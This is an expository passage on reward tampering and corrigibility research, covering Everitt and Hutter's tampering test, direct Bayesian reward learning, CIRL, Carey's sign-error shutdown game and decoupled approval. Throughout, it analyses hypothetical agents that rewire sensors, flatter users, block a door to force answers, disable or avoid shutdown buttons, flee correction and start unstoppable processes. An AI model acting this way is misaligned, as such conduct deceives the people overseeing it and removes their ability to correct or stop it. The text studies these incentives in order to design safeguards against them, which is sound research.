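### Using the test as a constraint

A designer who can't supply the right likelihood may still be able to forbid policies that exploit the wrong one. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed an early version of such a rule for an agent that treats its reward signal as evidence of the intended reward. For each state, the agent makes two predictions of the signal. The first uses everything the agent knows about the world, including any damage to its sensors. The second assumes that the signal accurately reports the intended reward,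 and uses the agent's current beliefs about that reward. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action might lead to.

Suppose an agent has no idea which chess positions are wins, and the possible rewards are 1, 0 and −1. If it rewires its sensor to always report 1, the first prediction gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, and the second gives it 1/3. The predictions differ, so the action fails the check. The designer doesn't have to foresee this trick or examine the agent's internal workings to find out whether it has changed a sensor. The flattering assistant also fails, because the true chance of a thumbs-up is 0.925 and the learner that ignores flattery predicts 0.60.

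If an action passes the check, the agent's expected belief after the action equals its current belief. The agent can still learn, because the equality holds only on average. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

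They prove that, for actions that pass, the agent's value function reduces to

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · P(Θ) · R(S; Θ)

where the sum runs over states and candidate rewards. The reward signal has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by making it larger. Without the constraint, the same agent's value for an action equals the expected signal, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Learning about the intended reward therefore gives no protection by itself if the learner takes every signal at face value.

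The 2018 report extends the test from single actions to whole policies, for a system in which the agent and the reward model are separate. For each candidate reward, the test compares the probability the reward model assigns now with the probability the agent expects it to assign after the agent follows a given policy. The agent may use the policy only if the two probabilities match for every candidate.

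Everitt and Hutter give an example of what this can prevent. A reward model stores scores for past histories in a table and looks up the latest entry. The correct score for every history is below 1/2. One policy leaves the table alone, and the other keeps adding an entry of 1 for whatever the agent has just done. Without a constraint, the agent prefers the second policy because it earns 1 at every step. The two policies can't both pass the test. More generally, they also prove that if two policies pass the test and differ only in the feedback they produce, the agent has no preference between them.

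That proof covers only what the agent gains from the feedback itself. An agent may also choose a policy for its other effects on the world and corrupt the feedback as a side effect. For example, a cleaning robot taking the shortest route through a server room might pull out the cable that carries its ratings. The constraint also has the limitation shown in the chess example. If rewards of 1 and −1 are equally likely, a sensor that reverses them produces the same predictions as one that works, so the constraint allows the reversal.

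The test also relies on the agent's own forecast of how people will react. If the agent underestimates the effect of flattery, flattery will pass the test. In practice the forecast and the belief will never match exactly, so the designer has to allow some tolerance, and training will then tend to favour policies that use all of it.

### When no policy passes

The 2016 proof assumes that at least one action satisfies the constraint. This assumption can fail innocently, because the agent has information that the reward model hasn't yet learned.

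Suppose the assistant in the flattery example has checked its answer and is 90% sure that it is good, while the reward model still gives this a probability of 0.5. If the answer is plain, the assistant expects a thumbs-up with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The reward model's expected later belief is then 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 0.65. With flattery it is 0.72. Neither equals 0.5, so both policies fail the test, even though the plain answer would only move the reward model towards the truth. A policy that stopped the user from reacting at all would pass, because the belief would stay at 0.5, but this is the opposite of what the designer wants.

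To fix this, Everitt and Hutter suggest in a footnote that the test compare each policy with a default policy instead of with the present belief. If the default is to answer plainly, the benchmark becomes 0.65, so the plain answer passes and flattery fails. But the result depends on the default. If a company used the current version of its assistant as the default, and that version already flattered people, the benchmark would be 0.72, so flattery would pass and plain answers would fail.

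Armstrong and colleagues describe another repair, which adjusts the learned reward functions until the process is unriggable, without forbidding anything. Suppose the father will certainly say banker, the mother will say banker or doctor with equal probability, and asking the father is the default. On average, asking the father yields the banker reward, and asking the mother yields an even mixture of the banker and doctor rewards. To make these averages equal, the method adds half the banker reward to whatever the mother says and subtracts half the doctor reward. If she says doctor, the child ends up with an equal mixture of the two. If she says banker, the child gets 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The average now matches the father's answer, but neither result is what the mother said, and the second penalizes the child for success as a doctor.

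Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a strict version of the test is hard to meet in such systems. Designers of an unriggable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be nearly unriggable and still easy to correct.

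## What Bayesian learning of the intended reward guarantees

An agent can exploit a naive reward model by using information that the model leaves out, such as the fool's habit of approving of everything. Direct learning has no separate reward model. The agent updates its own belief about the intended reward by Bayes' rule and tries to do well under that reward.

### How the agent scores a plan

For each policy π, a direct learning agent calculates

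V(π) = Σ P(S, D | π) · Σ P(Θ* | S, D) · R(S; Θ*)

Here S and D stand for whole sequences of states and feedback, past and future, and R(S; Θ*) is the total reward of the states. The outer sum runs over the possible sequences and the inner one over the candidate intended rewards. In a large world the agent can't list every sequence, but it can sample them:

1. Take a policy and simulate one possible future, including the states it leads to and the feedback the user would give along the way.
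2. Add this future to what has already happened, and use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each candidate reward given all the states and feedback.
3. Score the simulated states by their average reward under those probabilities.
4. Repeat with other simulated futures, and take the average score as the value of the policy. Then choose the policy with the highest value.

Feedback enters only in step 2, as evidence. A thumbs-up adds nothing to the score by itself.

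Everitt and colleagues warn programmers against an easy mistake in step 2, which is to infer a best guess of Θ* from the feedback received so far and score every simulated future with it. On the rocks and diamonds board, the best guess before any feedback is that both items are worth 0. Every plan would then score 0, and the agent would have no reason to ask anyone. If the agent also learns from the feedback in each simulated future, it can see the value of a plan such as "visit the expert, then bring in whatever the expert approves of".

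In the previous section's calculation, that plan earned an average intended score of 1, and visiting the fool earned 0. A direct learner also values the plans at 1 and 0, because its likelihood gives the fool's approval a probability of 1 whatever the user wants. The approval therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule, and each of the four users still has a probability of 1/4 after the visit.

### Why the agent can't plan to change its mind

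A direct learning agent uses the same probabilities to predict feedback and to learn from it. For any policy π, its expected later belief is therefore

Σ P(D | π) · P(Θ* | D, π) = Σ P(Θ*) · P(D | Θ*, π) = P(Θ*)

The first step is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible feedback add up to 1 under each candidate. The agent can expect to become more certain, but not of a particular answer. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report gives the extreme case, in which an agent finds a way to obtain a particular stream of feedback with certainty. That feedback would have no effect on the agent's belief, because the agent already knew what it would be.

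The agent doesn't have to know in advance who is a fool. Suppose it meets a stranger who is equally likely to be the expert or the fool. If the stranger approves of both items, the probability that the user wants both rises from 0.25 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 0.4. If the stranger rejects either item, the stranger must be the expert, and the probability falls to 0. The stranger approves of both items with probability 0.625, so the expected probability after the feedback is 0.625 × 0.4, or 0.25, the same as before.

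This protects the user only from shifts that the agent can predict. A direct learner that doesn't know about the effect of flattery has no reason to flatter, but it can still flatter by accident and misread the thumbs-ups that follow.

Everitt and Hutter note that such an agent may come to prefer situations that received favorable but corrupted feedback. Suppose that a cleaning robot's only feedback is a number from a sensor, and that the number sticks at its maximum after the robot spills water on the sensor. "The user likes spilled water" and "water breaks the sensor" predict the same number. If the robot started with equal belief in both explanations, its beliefs will stay equal no matter how many more readings it gets from that sensor. The robot may now repeat the spill, even though it didn't plan the first one to fool itself. Feedback about other situations, which the next section covers,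 can help it tell the two explanations apart.

### A game with a user who knows the reward

The best-known version of direct learning treats the user as a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. At each step both see the state and choose an action, and the next state depends on both actions. Both receive the same reward, R(S, human's action, robot's action; Θ*), but only the human knows Θ*. The robot starts with a prior over Θ* and learns by watching the human's actions.

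Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour. If a robot adopted that reward as its own, then after observing someone who wants coffee, it would try to drink coffee itself. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's objective is always the human's reward, so if it learns that the human wants coffee, it has a reason to make them some.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies for the human and robot can be found by solving a decision problem with a single decision-maker. The robot needs only the current state and its belief about Θ*, not the whole history. The reduced problem is still hard to solve. The result also assumes that the human and robot can agree on their policies before the human learns Θ*, which real users and robots can't do.

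Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human also has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. That total is about 4 higher, although the human's own two items are worth 0.02 less.

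The Boltzmann likelihood in its usual form describes people who choose what is best for them as if nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to behave differently when they know a robot is watching. In their navigation experiment, a demonstration by the most efficient route showed the robot where the highest reward was, but little else, while a deliberately instructive route passed both areas of high reward and gave the robot a better estimate of the reward.

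### Three assumptions

Because the belief can't move in a planned direction, a direct learner gains nothing by collecting false approval. Everitt and colleagues want to establish something stronger, that the agent has only one possible reason to influence the feedback at all. For this they need three assumptions:

- Feedback does not itself change the state.
- The intended reward does not influence how the state changes.
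- The reward does not depend on the feedback.

If feedback changes neither the state nor the reward, every path from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, so the agent can use feedback only as information. If the intended reward, Θ*, doesn't influence how the state changes, the agent can learn only about Θ* from the feedback. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only instrumental goal a direct learner can have for the feedback is to make it more informative about Θ*.

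All three assumptions can fail in ordinary products. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Why the agent may then want to influence the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback does not change the state | A shop publishes each customer's rating, and other customers read it | A high rating brings in customers, whatever the rater really thought |
| The intended reward does not influence how the state changes | The user walks about the house and acts on their own wishes | Feedback helps the agent predict what the user will do |
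| The reward does not depend on the feedback | The user enjoys giving praise, so praise is part of what they want | Praise raises the reward directly |

A footnote in the paper adds a condition for agents that don't yet know how the world works. The unknown facts about the world must not influence the feedback, and they must be unconnected with what the user wants. Few users meet this condition. If someone tells a delivery robot "not that way, the bridge is icy", their feedback depends on the state of the bridge as well as on what they want, so the robot may seek more such feedback as an easy way to learn about the weather.

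### When the user acts in the same world

The guarantee assumes that Θ* doesn't influence how the state changes. This assumption fails whenever a user acts on their own wishes. The methods for reading wishes from the state of a room depend on this influence, and so does CIRL, where the human's action helps determine the next state. If the human's action counts as feedback, feedback changes the state. If it counts as part of how the world changes, Θ* influences how the state changes. So the guarantee doesn't cover CIRL in general, even though Everitt and colleagues cite it as a case of direct learning. This conclusion is an inference from the two sets of definitions.

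An invented example shows the difference between the two uses of feedback. A robot can mop one of two corridors before breakfast. Mopping a corridor has a reward of 1, and the user slipping on a wet floor has a reward of −5. The user will fetch either tea from the pantry on the left or coffee from the kitchen on the right, with equal probability. The user always gets the drink without help, so the robot's choice of corridor doesn't affect which drink it is. The robot can ask "Tea or coffee?" without losing any reward.

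| What the robot does | Average reward if the user stays in bed | Average reward if the user fetches a drink |
|---|---|---|
| Mops nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Mops one corridor without asking | 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 |
| Asks, then mops the corridor the user won't use | 1 | 1 |

Asking the question raises the robot's best average score from 0 to 1 when the user gets up, but makes no difference when the user stays in bed. The robot already knows how to score every result of its mopping, so the whole gain comes from predicting where the user will walk.

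Everitt and colleagues argue the first part of this, which is that if the other two assumptions hold, a direct learner can use feedback only as information. They also mention, for a different kind of agent, that a user's reaction might reveal useful information about how the state will change. The application to direct learning and the calculation are inferences from their diagram. A further inference is that there may be no natural limit to which of the user's wishes are useful for the robot to learn about, because any wish that affects where the user goes is useful to a robot that mops floors, including wishes the user would rather keep private.

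Even if this assumption fails, the agent can't expect to steer its belief, for example toward an easier goal. The average in the proof can be taken over states as well as feedback, and the result is the same whether or not the states depend on Θ*. The agent does have more reasons to collect information, however.

A comparison of two formal models leads to the same conclusion. Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, translates between the reward tampering paper, which separates states from feedback, and his paper with colleagues on riggable learning, which has a single history of observations produced by an environment μ. In the translation, μ corresponds to the world and Θ* together. From the agent's point of view, what the user wants is therefore one more fact about its environment. Both states and feedback can reveal that fact, so an uninfluenceable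 process doesn't require the assumption that states carry no information about it.

The environment and the rule connecting facts to rewards in the riggability model together correspond to the world and Θ* in the reward tampering model, but the individual parts are not equivalent. Armstrong notes that the environment contains more information than the world does. The rule contains correspondingly less than Θ*. In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey suggests that a learning process is uninfluenceable if the feedback has no effect on the reward function in any single case, and unriggable if the effects cancel out on average. He offers this as a guess, but it fits the chess agent in the previous section, whose switch reverses the goal every time and leaves the average unchanged.

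### Getting an answer by force

The 2019 version of the reward tampering paper states that agents of this kind have no incentive to tamper with feedback. The 2021 version makes the weaker claim that the only instrumental goal they may have is to make feedback more informative. The mathematics hardly changed. The 2019 version already noted the incentive to gain information, but called it typically desirable and didn't count it as tampering. The 2021 version still calls it often desirable, but adds the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences.

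Such an interrogation isn't feedback tampering, because the answers may be honest. On the board, asking the expert raises the average score from 0 to 1. Suppose a busy expert answers a polite question half the time, but always answers a robot that blocks the door. Asking politely then raises the average score by 0.5 and blocking the door raises it by 1, so the robot will block the door unless it expects the harm to the user to exceed 0.5.

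The candidate rewards on the board concern only diamonds and rocks, not the expert's freedom to leave the room, so no amount of feedback can teach the robot that blocking the door is wrong. If the designer adds a third number for how bad it is for the expert to be detained, the robot's uncertainty starts to help. A robot that thinks this number is equally likely to be 0 or 2 expects it to be 1, so it asks politely instead of blocking the door. Direct learning thus makes the robot careful only about the harms that its candidate rewards include.

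Armstrong and colleagues' results on uninfluenceable learning leave the same gap, because the agent may still speed up its learning by undesirable means.

### A robot with a sign error

The examples so far have assumed that the agent's model of the user and the task is correct. The 2019 version of the reward tampering paper describes a case on the board where the likelihood gives the expert and the fool equal credibility. The agent may then visit both and average their answers. If the user wants no rocks, the expert says −1, the fool says +1, and the average is 0.

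A larger mistake can make a robot ignore its user altogether. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a small game in which a human gives a robot orders and the robot decides whether to follow them. The human's reward depends on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The robot is uncertain about θ and learns about it from the orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot score the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

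A robot with the sign error takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. It can infer from its orders that θ is 1 and still choose the wrong action. This happens in 5% of games and loses 50 each time, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. No other game can yield more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

Carey then adds a shutdown action worth 0 and tries several ways to make the robot use it.

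| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Can the human expect a positive reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| Programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 on average |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the states where shutdown is possible | Avoids them | No |
| The robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the error | No, the average is 0 |
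| Shutting down earns what the robot expected from carrying on, and avoiding the button has a small cost | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but avoiding the button brings a small benefit | Avoids the button | No |

The last two rows show that the repair is fragile. A trivial gain or loss from avoiding the button determines whether the human can stop a robot that is about to lose 50 points. The robot might gain, for instance, by using the button's parts for something else.

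The case for the Bayesian robot rests on a theorem from *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which Carey summarises. If the robot has the correct posterior over θ, the human is on average no worse off when the robot departs from orders. The robot disobeys only when it has good evidence that the order was a mistake, as a taxi driver might ignore a drunk passenger who insists on turning into a canal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the resulting debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey does.

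The theorem is correct, but Carey's robot doesn't meet its condition. He also argues that people want a shutdown button for when the other safeguards, including the robot's own model, have failed. An argument that assumes a correct model can't show that the button will work then. A small module that obeys shutdown orders is also much easier to check than a complete prior and reward function. On the question of shutdown, Carey has the better argument. For everyday instructions, where little is at stake and the user may well be wrong, some disobedience may be worth having.

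Milli and colleagues also proposed a safeguard in which the robot follows every order for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replies that a system that handles only some kinds of error will still resist correction for the rest. For example, a sign error in the value of deep water won't affect any predictions while the robot is tested on a dry floor.

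A designer might instead have the robot treat its own reward formula and likelihood as uncertain. If Carey's robot assigned even a small probability to a sign error, it would have some reason to listen. But he points out that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and full Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers will have to use approximations, which can also contain errors.

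### When the agent thinks it knows enough

Even a direct learner without errors stops deferring to the user at some point. Suppose a robot's plan is worth +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The user presses the off button with probability 0.95 if the plan is bad, and by mistake with probability 0.05 if it is good.

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Belief after the user presses the button | Value of leaving the button working | Value of disabling it and carrying on |
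|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.94 if the robot obeys | 0.98 |

At a confidence of 0.90, the robot switches off when the user presses the button, and it has a reason to keep the button working. At 0.99, it concludes that the press was probably a mistake. The change comes at 0.95, the user's own reliability, because above that level the robot expects to do better than the user.

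If 0.99 is the right probability, ignoring the button is correct 84% of the time. But the robot may have reached 0.99 by misreading its evidence, for example by counting the days it guarded a vase as proof that the user cares about the vase. If careful learning would have given 0.90, the robot should have obeyed the button. The robot can't detect this mistake, because it calculates its confidence with the same faulty likelihood. Errors in the likelihood therefore do the most harm late in learning, when the robot has seen a lot of feedback and the user may have stopped checking on it.

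Confidence also makes asking questions less valuable. If the user wants each item on the board with probability 0.9, asking the expert before bringing anything in raises the average reward by only 0.2, so the agent should not ask if walking to the expert reduces the reward by more than that. Skipping the question is sensible for rocks and diamonds, but a wrongly confident agent will also stop collecting the answers that might correct it.

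*Human Control* (2023) states conditions under which a CIRL robot is "shutdown aligned", meaning that it never keeps running when an attentive human would have asked it to stop. The robot must be able to work out the hidden variable behind the human's decision, must know everything else the human has observed, and must control whether it shuts down. The human must never ask for a shutdown when carrying on would be better. These conditions are sufficient, but they may not all be necessary. A user who sometimes presses the shutdown button by mistake breaks one of them, and a user who has noticed smoke that the robot can't detect breaks another.

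Other researchers use several objectives, rather than one, to make shutdown safe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximizing a single numerical reward can meet all five of its criteria for accepting human correction in every decision problem of a certain kind. These problems include an off switch, after which the reward is always 0, and an action that permanently replaces the reward with a high constant. The paper proposes giving the agent several rewards in a fixed order of priority, so that safety determines which actions are allowed before the task reward is considered.

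Part of this result doesn't carry over to direct learning. By definition, no action can replace the reward that a direct learner maximizes, so the learner gains nothing by overwriting a stored number. The off switch is still a problem, because being switched off is worth 0, which is a loss for a direct learner that confidently expects a positive reward from carrying on.

Everitt and colleagues propose keeping direct learning but letting people correct it. In the 2019 version, they suggest representing the likelihood in the diagram as something the user can change, and designing the agent to be indifferent to such changes. They warn that without something like this, a direct learner with a wrong likelihood may resist any correction. The 2021 version extends the proposal to the whole learning process. If the inference starts to go wrong, the user can replace it with one that simply returns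 the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to prevent this. A person still has to notice the error, which will be hard if the agent has stopped asking questions and appears to be working well.

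## Objectives that keep influenced feedback out of the reward

A direct learner has no incentive to collect false approval if its likelihood correctly accounts for every way it might have affected the user, but few designers can supply such a likelihood. Several other designs still learn from the user's feedback but change the agent's objective so that it gains less, or nothing, by influencing that feedback.

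### Planning with the current estimate

The simplest of these designs keeps the naive reward model and changes only how the agent scores its plans. At time t, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the reward estimate Θₜ from the feedback it has so far.
2. It simulates the states that each possible policy would lead to.
3. It scores all of these future states with Θₜ, including those it would reach after its estimate had changed.
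4. It takes the first action of the best policy and returns to step 1.

An ordinary agent with a naive reward model maximizes Σ R(Sₖ; Θₖ), so it scores each future state with the reward estimate it will have at that time. An agent can instead maximize Σ R(Sₖ; Θₜ), which scores every future state with its current estimate. Everitt and colleagues call this method current-reward-function optimization and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

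In the appendix's numerical example, the expert has already said that the user wants diamonds, but the ordinary agent visits the fool and then gathers an easy rock. An agent that plans with its current estimate scores this plan 0 because only diamonds have value under that estimate, so it looks for diamonds instead.

The agent must be able to apply the reward function to states it only imagines. If it instead learned to predict the reward signal from experience, and once stumbled on a way to tamper with its reward, it would correctly learn that high reward follows tampering and would again have an incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues warn that the two designs can look deceptively similar.

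### Fleeing the user or ignoring the future

The agent's later actions will follow its later estimates. A designer can build the agent to foresee this or to ignore it.

Suppose the agent's current reward estimate assigns 1 point to each rock collected, ten rocks are within reach, and the user is about to explain that rocks are unwanted. If the agent foresees that this will change its estimate, it predicts that it will stop collecting rocks after the conversation. Listening to the user therefore loses 10 points by its current estimate, so it will avoid the user if doing so loses fewer points.

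The causal influence diagram contains the path D₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. Normally, a path that runs through the agent's own later action gives the agent only a reason to seek information. But here the later action optimizes a different estimate of the reward, so the present agent has to treat it as another agent's action and has a reason to steer it toward its own current estimate.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a version of the rocks and diamonds board on which the expert and the fool both chase the agent to give it feedback. The agent that foresees changes runs from both. It adopts the values of whichever one catches it first, and from then on runs only from the other.

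An agent that ignores future changes to its reward estimate plans as if it will keep its present estimate to the end. In the example with ten rocks, it expects to collect all ten whether or not it meets the user, so it does not try to avoid the conversation. Once the user has spoken, its estimate changes and it stops collecting rocks. Its mistaken prediction of its own behaviour removes the incentive to tamper with feedback.

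The same mistake removes the agent's incentive to ask for feedback. On the original board, a direct learner would walk to the expert on purpose, but this agent wanders until it happens to meet the expert or the fool. Everitt and colleagues expect it to meet the expert first in most cases. Somebody else still has to arrange for good feedback to reach the agent, and they advise designers to make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback.

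The choice of training algorithm may also affect which kind of agent the designer gets. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available actions will follow. SARSA, another common method, uses the actions the agent goes on to take. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that SARSA may naturally produce agents that foresee changes and Q-learning agents that ignore them. A designer who wants an agent that ignores changes therefore has to check that the agent hasn't learned during training to anticipate being corrected.

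### The process nobody can stop

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward accepts correction when it comes but does nothing to keep correction possible. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Under the agent's current estimate, every diamond earns reward. The agent may even be able to predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and that the user will then try to change its reward. It starts the process anyway, because it ignores that change when planning.

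Suppose the unstoppable process makes 3 million diamonds, while a workshop that the user can close at any time could make 2.9 million. The first million diamonds are worth 1 each to the user, and each one after that is worth −1.

| Method | Diamonds the agent expects | Diamonds actually made | Intended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstoppable process | 3 million | 3 million | −1 million |
| Workshop | 2.9 million | 1 million, then the user closes it | 1 million |

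The agent chooses the unstoppable process to gain 0.1 million diamonds, not to escape correction. It gives no weight to the user's ability to close the workshop.

For similar reasons, the agent won't repair a broken microphone through which the user gives feedback, and it may accidentally cut the user off. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the reward model has to be accurate enough to reject any plan that would take effective control away from the user, and that training it must take priority over improving the agent's policy. They suggest that previously trained agents could help the user judge plans. They write that it is an open question whether designers can make a reward model this reliable in a complicated environment, and that experiments may be the best way to answer it.

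The guarantee also requires that a change in the reward estimate affects the world only through the agent's later actions. If a trading partner inspects the agent's reward function before signing a contract, the agent may gain by changing that function.

### Feedback the user would have given

Another way to protect the feedback is to take it from a world in which the agent behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only try to find out what that person wrote. If they tell it to maximize the reward that somebody will write there in an hour, it can write the note itself. They can instead tell it to maximize the reward that somebody would have written there an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but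 that note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

Leaving the agent switched off is one example of a safe policy, a fixed way of behaving that nobody has optimized against the feedback. Armstrong and colleagues show that a safe policy can make any learning process uninfluenceable:

P(Θ | μ) = Σ P(h | π_safe, μ) · P(Θ | h)

The sum runs over the histories h that the safe policy π_safe would produce in the environment μ. P(Θ | h) is the original learning process, which may be riggable. The agent can learn about μ but can't change μ or π_safe, so the right-hand side doesn't depend on the agent's actions. In the experiments with the two parents, the comparison agent got its reward this way, with a safe policy of walking straight to the mother.

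Everitt and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure for an agent that learns from feedback. To score a plan, the agent does the following:

1. It simulates the states and feedback that the plan would lead to.
2. It uses them, together with everything that has already happened, to infer the intended reward and how the world works.
3. It goes back in its model to the starting state and predicts the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed the safe policy from there. This is the counterfactual feedback, written D̃.
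4. It gives D̃ to a naive reward model, which returns an estimate Θ̃.
5. It scores the states from step 1 with Θ̃.

The agent scores the states in its plan by a standard that comes from the safe policy. Real feedback still helps the agent predict the counterfactual feedback in step 3, so the agent has a reason to keep real feedback informative, though not to make it favourable. The agent also expects its estimate to change as it learns, which may make it more careful about starting processes that nobody can stop.

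On the rocks and diamonds board, Everitt and colleagues use a safe policy that keeps the agent in the left half, where it can reach the expert but not the fool. The counterfactual feedback is therefore always the expert's answer. The agent learns nothing about that answer by visiting the fool, so it values a visit to the expert at 1 and a visit to the fool at 0, as a direct learner would.

### When the safe policy learns too little

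The safe policy limits how useful the counterfactual feedback can be. If the safe policy never meets anyone on the board, both signals stay at 0 and every plan scores 0, so the agent has no reason to bring anything in.

Less extreme cases can be worse. Suppose that the safe policy moves partly at random and meets at most one of the two people (the probabilities here are invented).

| Chance of meeting the expert | Chance of meeting the fool | Average estimate for a wanted item | Average estimate for an unwanted item |
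|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the agent still prefers the right items, but visiting the expert raises its expected score by only 0.1 instead of 1. If the walk reduces the score by more than 0.1, the agent won't ask. In the third row, the safe policy meets the fool so often that even unwanted items have a positive value. The agent therefore brings in everything, even though it hasn't manipulated anyone.

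The problem becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable than its safe policy. Suppose a writing assistant's safe policy produces only short summaries of news articles. The user's reactions to those summaries may show a preference for plain language, but they give little evidence of which risks the user would accept in a contract. A more capable safe policy would draw out more relevant reactions, but it would also have more ways to influence the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the safe policy in a closed simulation until it is reasonably competent but still below human level. This limits both the policy's influence on the user and what the designer can learn from the feedback.

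The calculation is about as demanding as full Bayesian inference, because the agent has to reason about events that never happened. The naive reward model's task is easier, though, because its only input is feedback that the safe policy would have produced, which can be taken at face value. The result also doesn't depend on how the designer describes the candidate rewards, as long as the predicted feedback stays the same. But the agent still needs a likelihood to infer counterfactual feedback from real feedback. If it believes that the fool's answers usually match the expert's, a visit to the fool will mislead it here too.

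Armstrong and colleagues add that the terms of such a reward need definitions. If an agent's reward is "what the mother would say if asked", somebody has to specify what counts as a mother and what counts as asking.

Everitt and colleagues describe Armstrong's proposal to randomize whether anyone reads a question-answering system's answer, and to train the system only when nobody does. For example, a system might forecast next month's sales every day, with the forecast kept sealed on a random one in twenty days. If its score comes only from sealed forecasts, the system gains nothing by making a forecast that would frighten managers and change sales.

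User reactions don't allow this, because nobody can react to an answer they haven't read. A designer could instead give a fixed version of the system to a small random group of users and fit the reward model to their reactions alone. The data would then stay the same no matter how much the version in training pleased its own users. This suggestion extrapolates from the theory, and it has the usual limitation that the group would react only to what the fixed version can do.

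### Feedback about somewhere else

The methods that use a safe policy or the current estimate change how the agent scores its plans, while decoupled feedback changes what the feedback is about.

An agent normally learns how good a state is while it is in that state. If being there also corrupts the feedback, the agent may never learn the state's true value. The cleaning robot that spilled water on its own sensor has this problem. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Corrupted Reward Signal* that learning is impossible if the corruption can take any form. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* with an agent whose feedback is always the same number, whatever the user thinks.

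The 2017 paper's remedy is to give the agent feedback about states other than the one it is in. The cleaning robot could ask about wet floors while its sensor is still dry, and the answer would count against the theory that the user likes them. If some of the reports may be false, the robot needs several. Suppose it can get a report about the kitchen floor from each of five rooms, and at most two of the reports are false. At least three are then true, so the robot can go by the majority. If three could be false, the robot can't rely on the majority because the majority itself might be false.

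Feedback about random states has the drawback that many of them have nothing to do with the agent's work. Uesato and colleagues therefore keep the feedback on the current state but have it concern a different action. Their method uses approval, the user's judgment of how good an action is once its long-term consequences are taken into account. In state s, one round of training goes like this:

1. The agent draws an action a from its policy.
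2. Independently, it draws a second action k from the same policy. This is the query.
3. It carries out a, and the world moves to the next state.
4. The user rates k, which the agent may not have carried out. The agent receives this rating with any corruption that a has caused.
5. Training makes k more likely in future if the rating is high, and less likely if it is low.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent works half the time and tampers the other half. The user's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to any rating that arrives in the same step.

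| Rating the agent receives | While it works | While it tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Query about working | 1 | 11 |
| Query about tampering | 0 | 10 |

An ordinary agent gets ratings only for the action it has just taken. It gets 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. The decoupled agent gets ratings for all four combinations of action taken and action queried, equally often. Its ratings average 6 for queries about working and 5 for queries about tampering, which preserves the difference of 1 in the user's true approval.

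Uesato and colleagues prove this for any tampering that adds the same amount to the rating whatever the query. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval and c the amount added. The average change to the policy's parameters is then proportional to

E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

Here ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction that makes query k more likely. The two parts of the second term separate because the agent draws k independently of the action that causes c. The last factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. So the second term disappears, and the average update is the same as if nobody had tampered.

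This holds only on average. A single query about tampering may coincide with a tampering action and get a rating of 10, so training is noisier than it would be with honest ratings.

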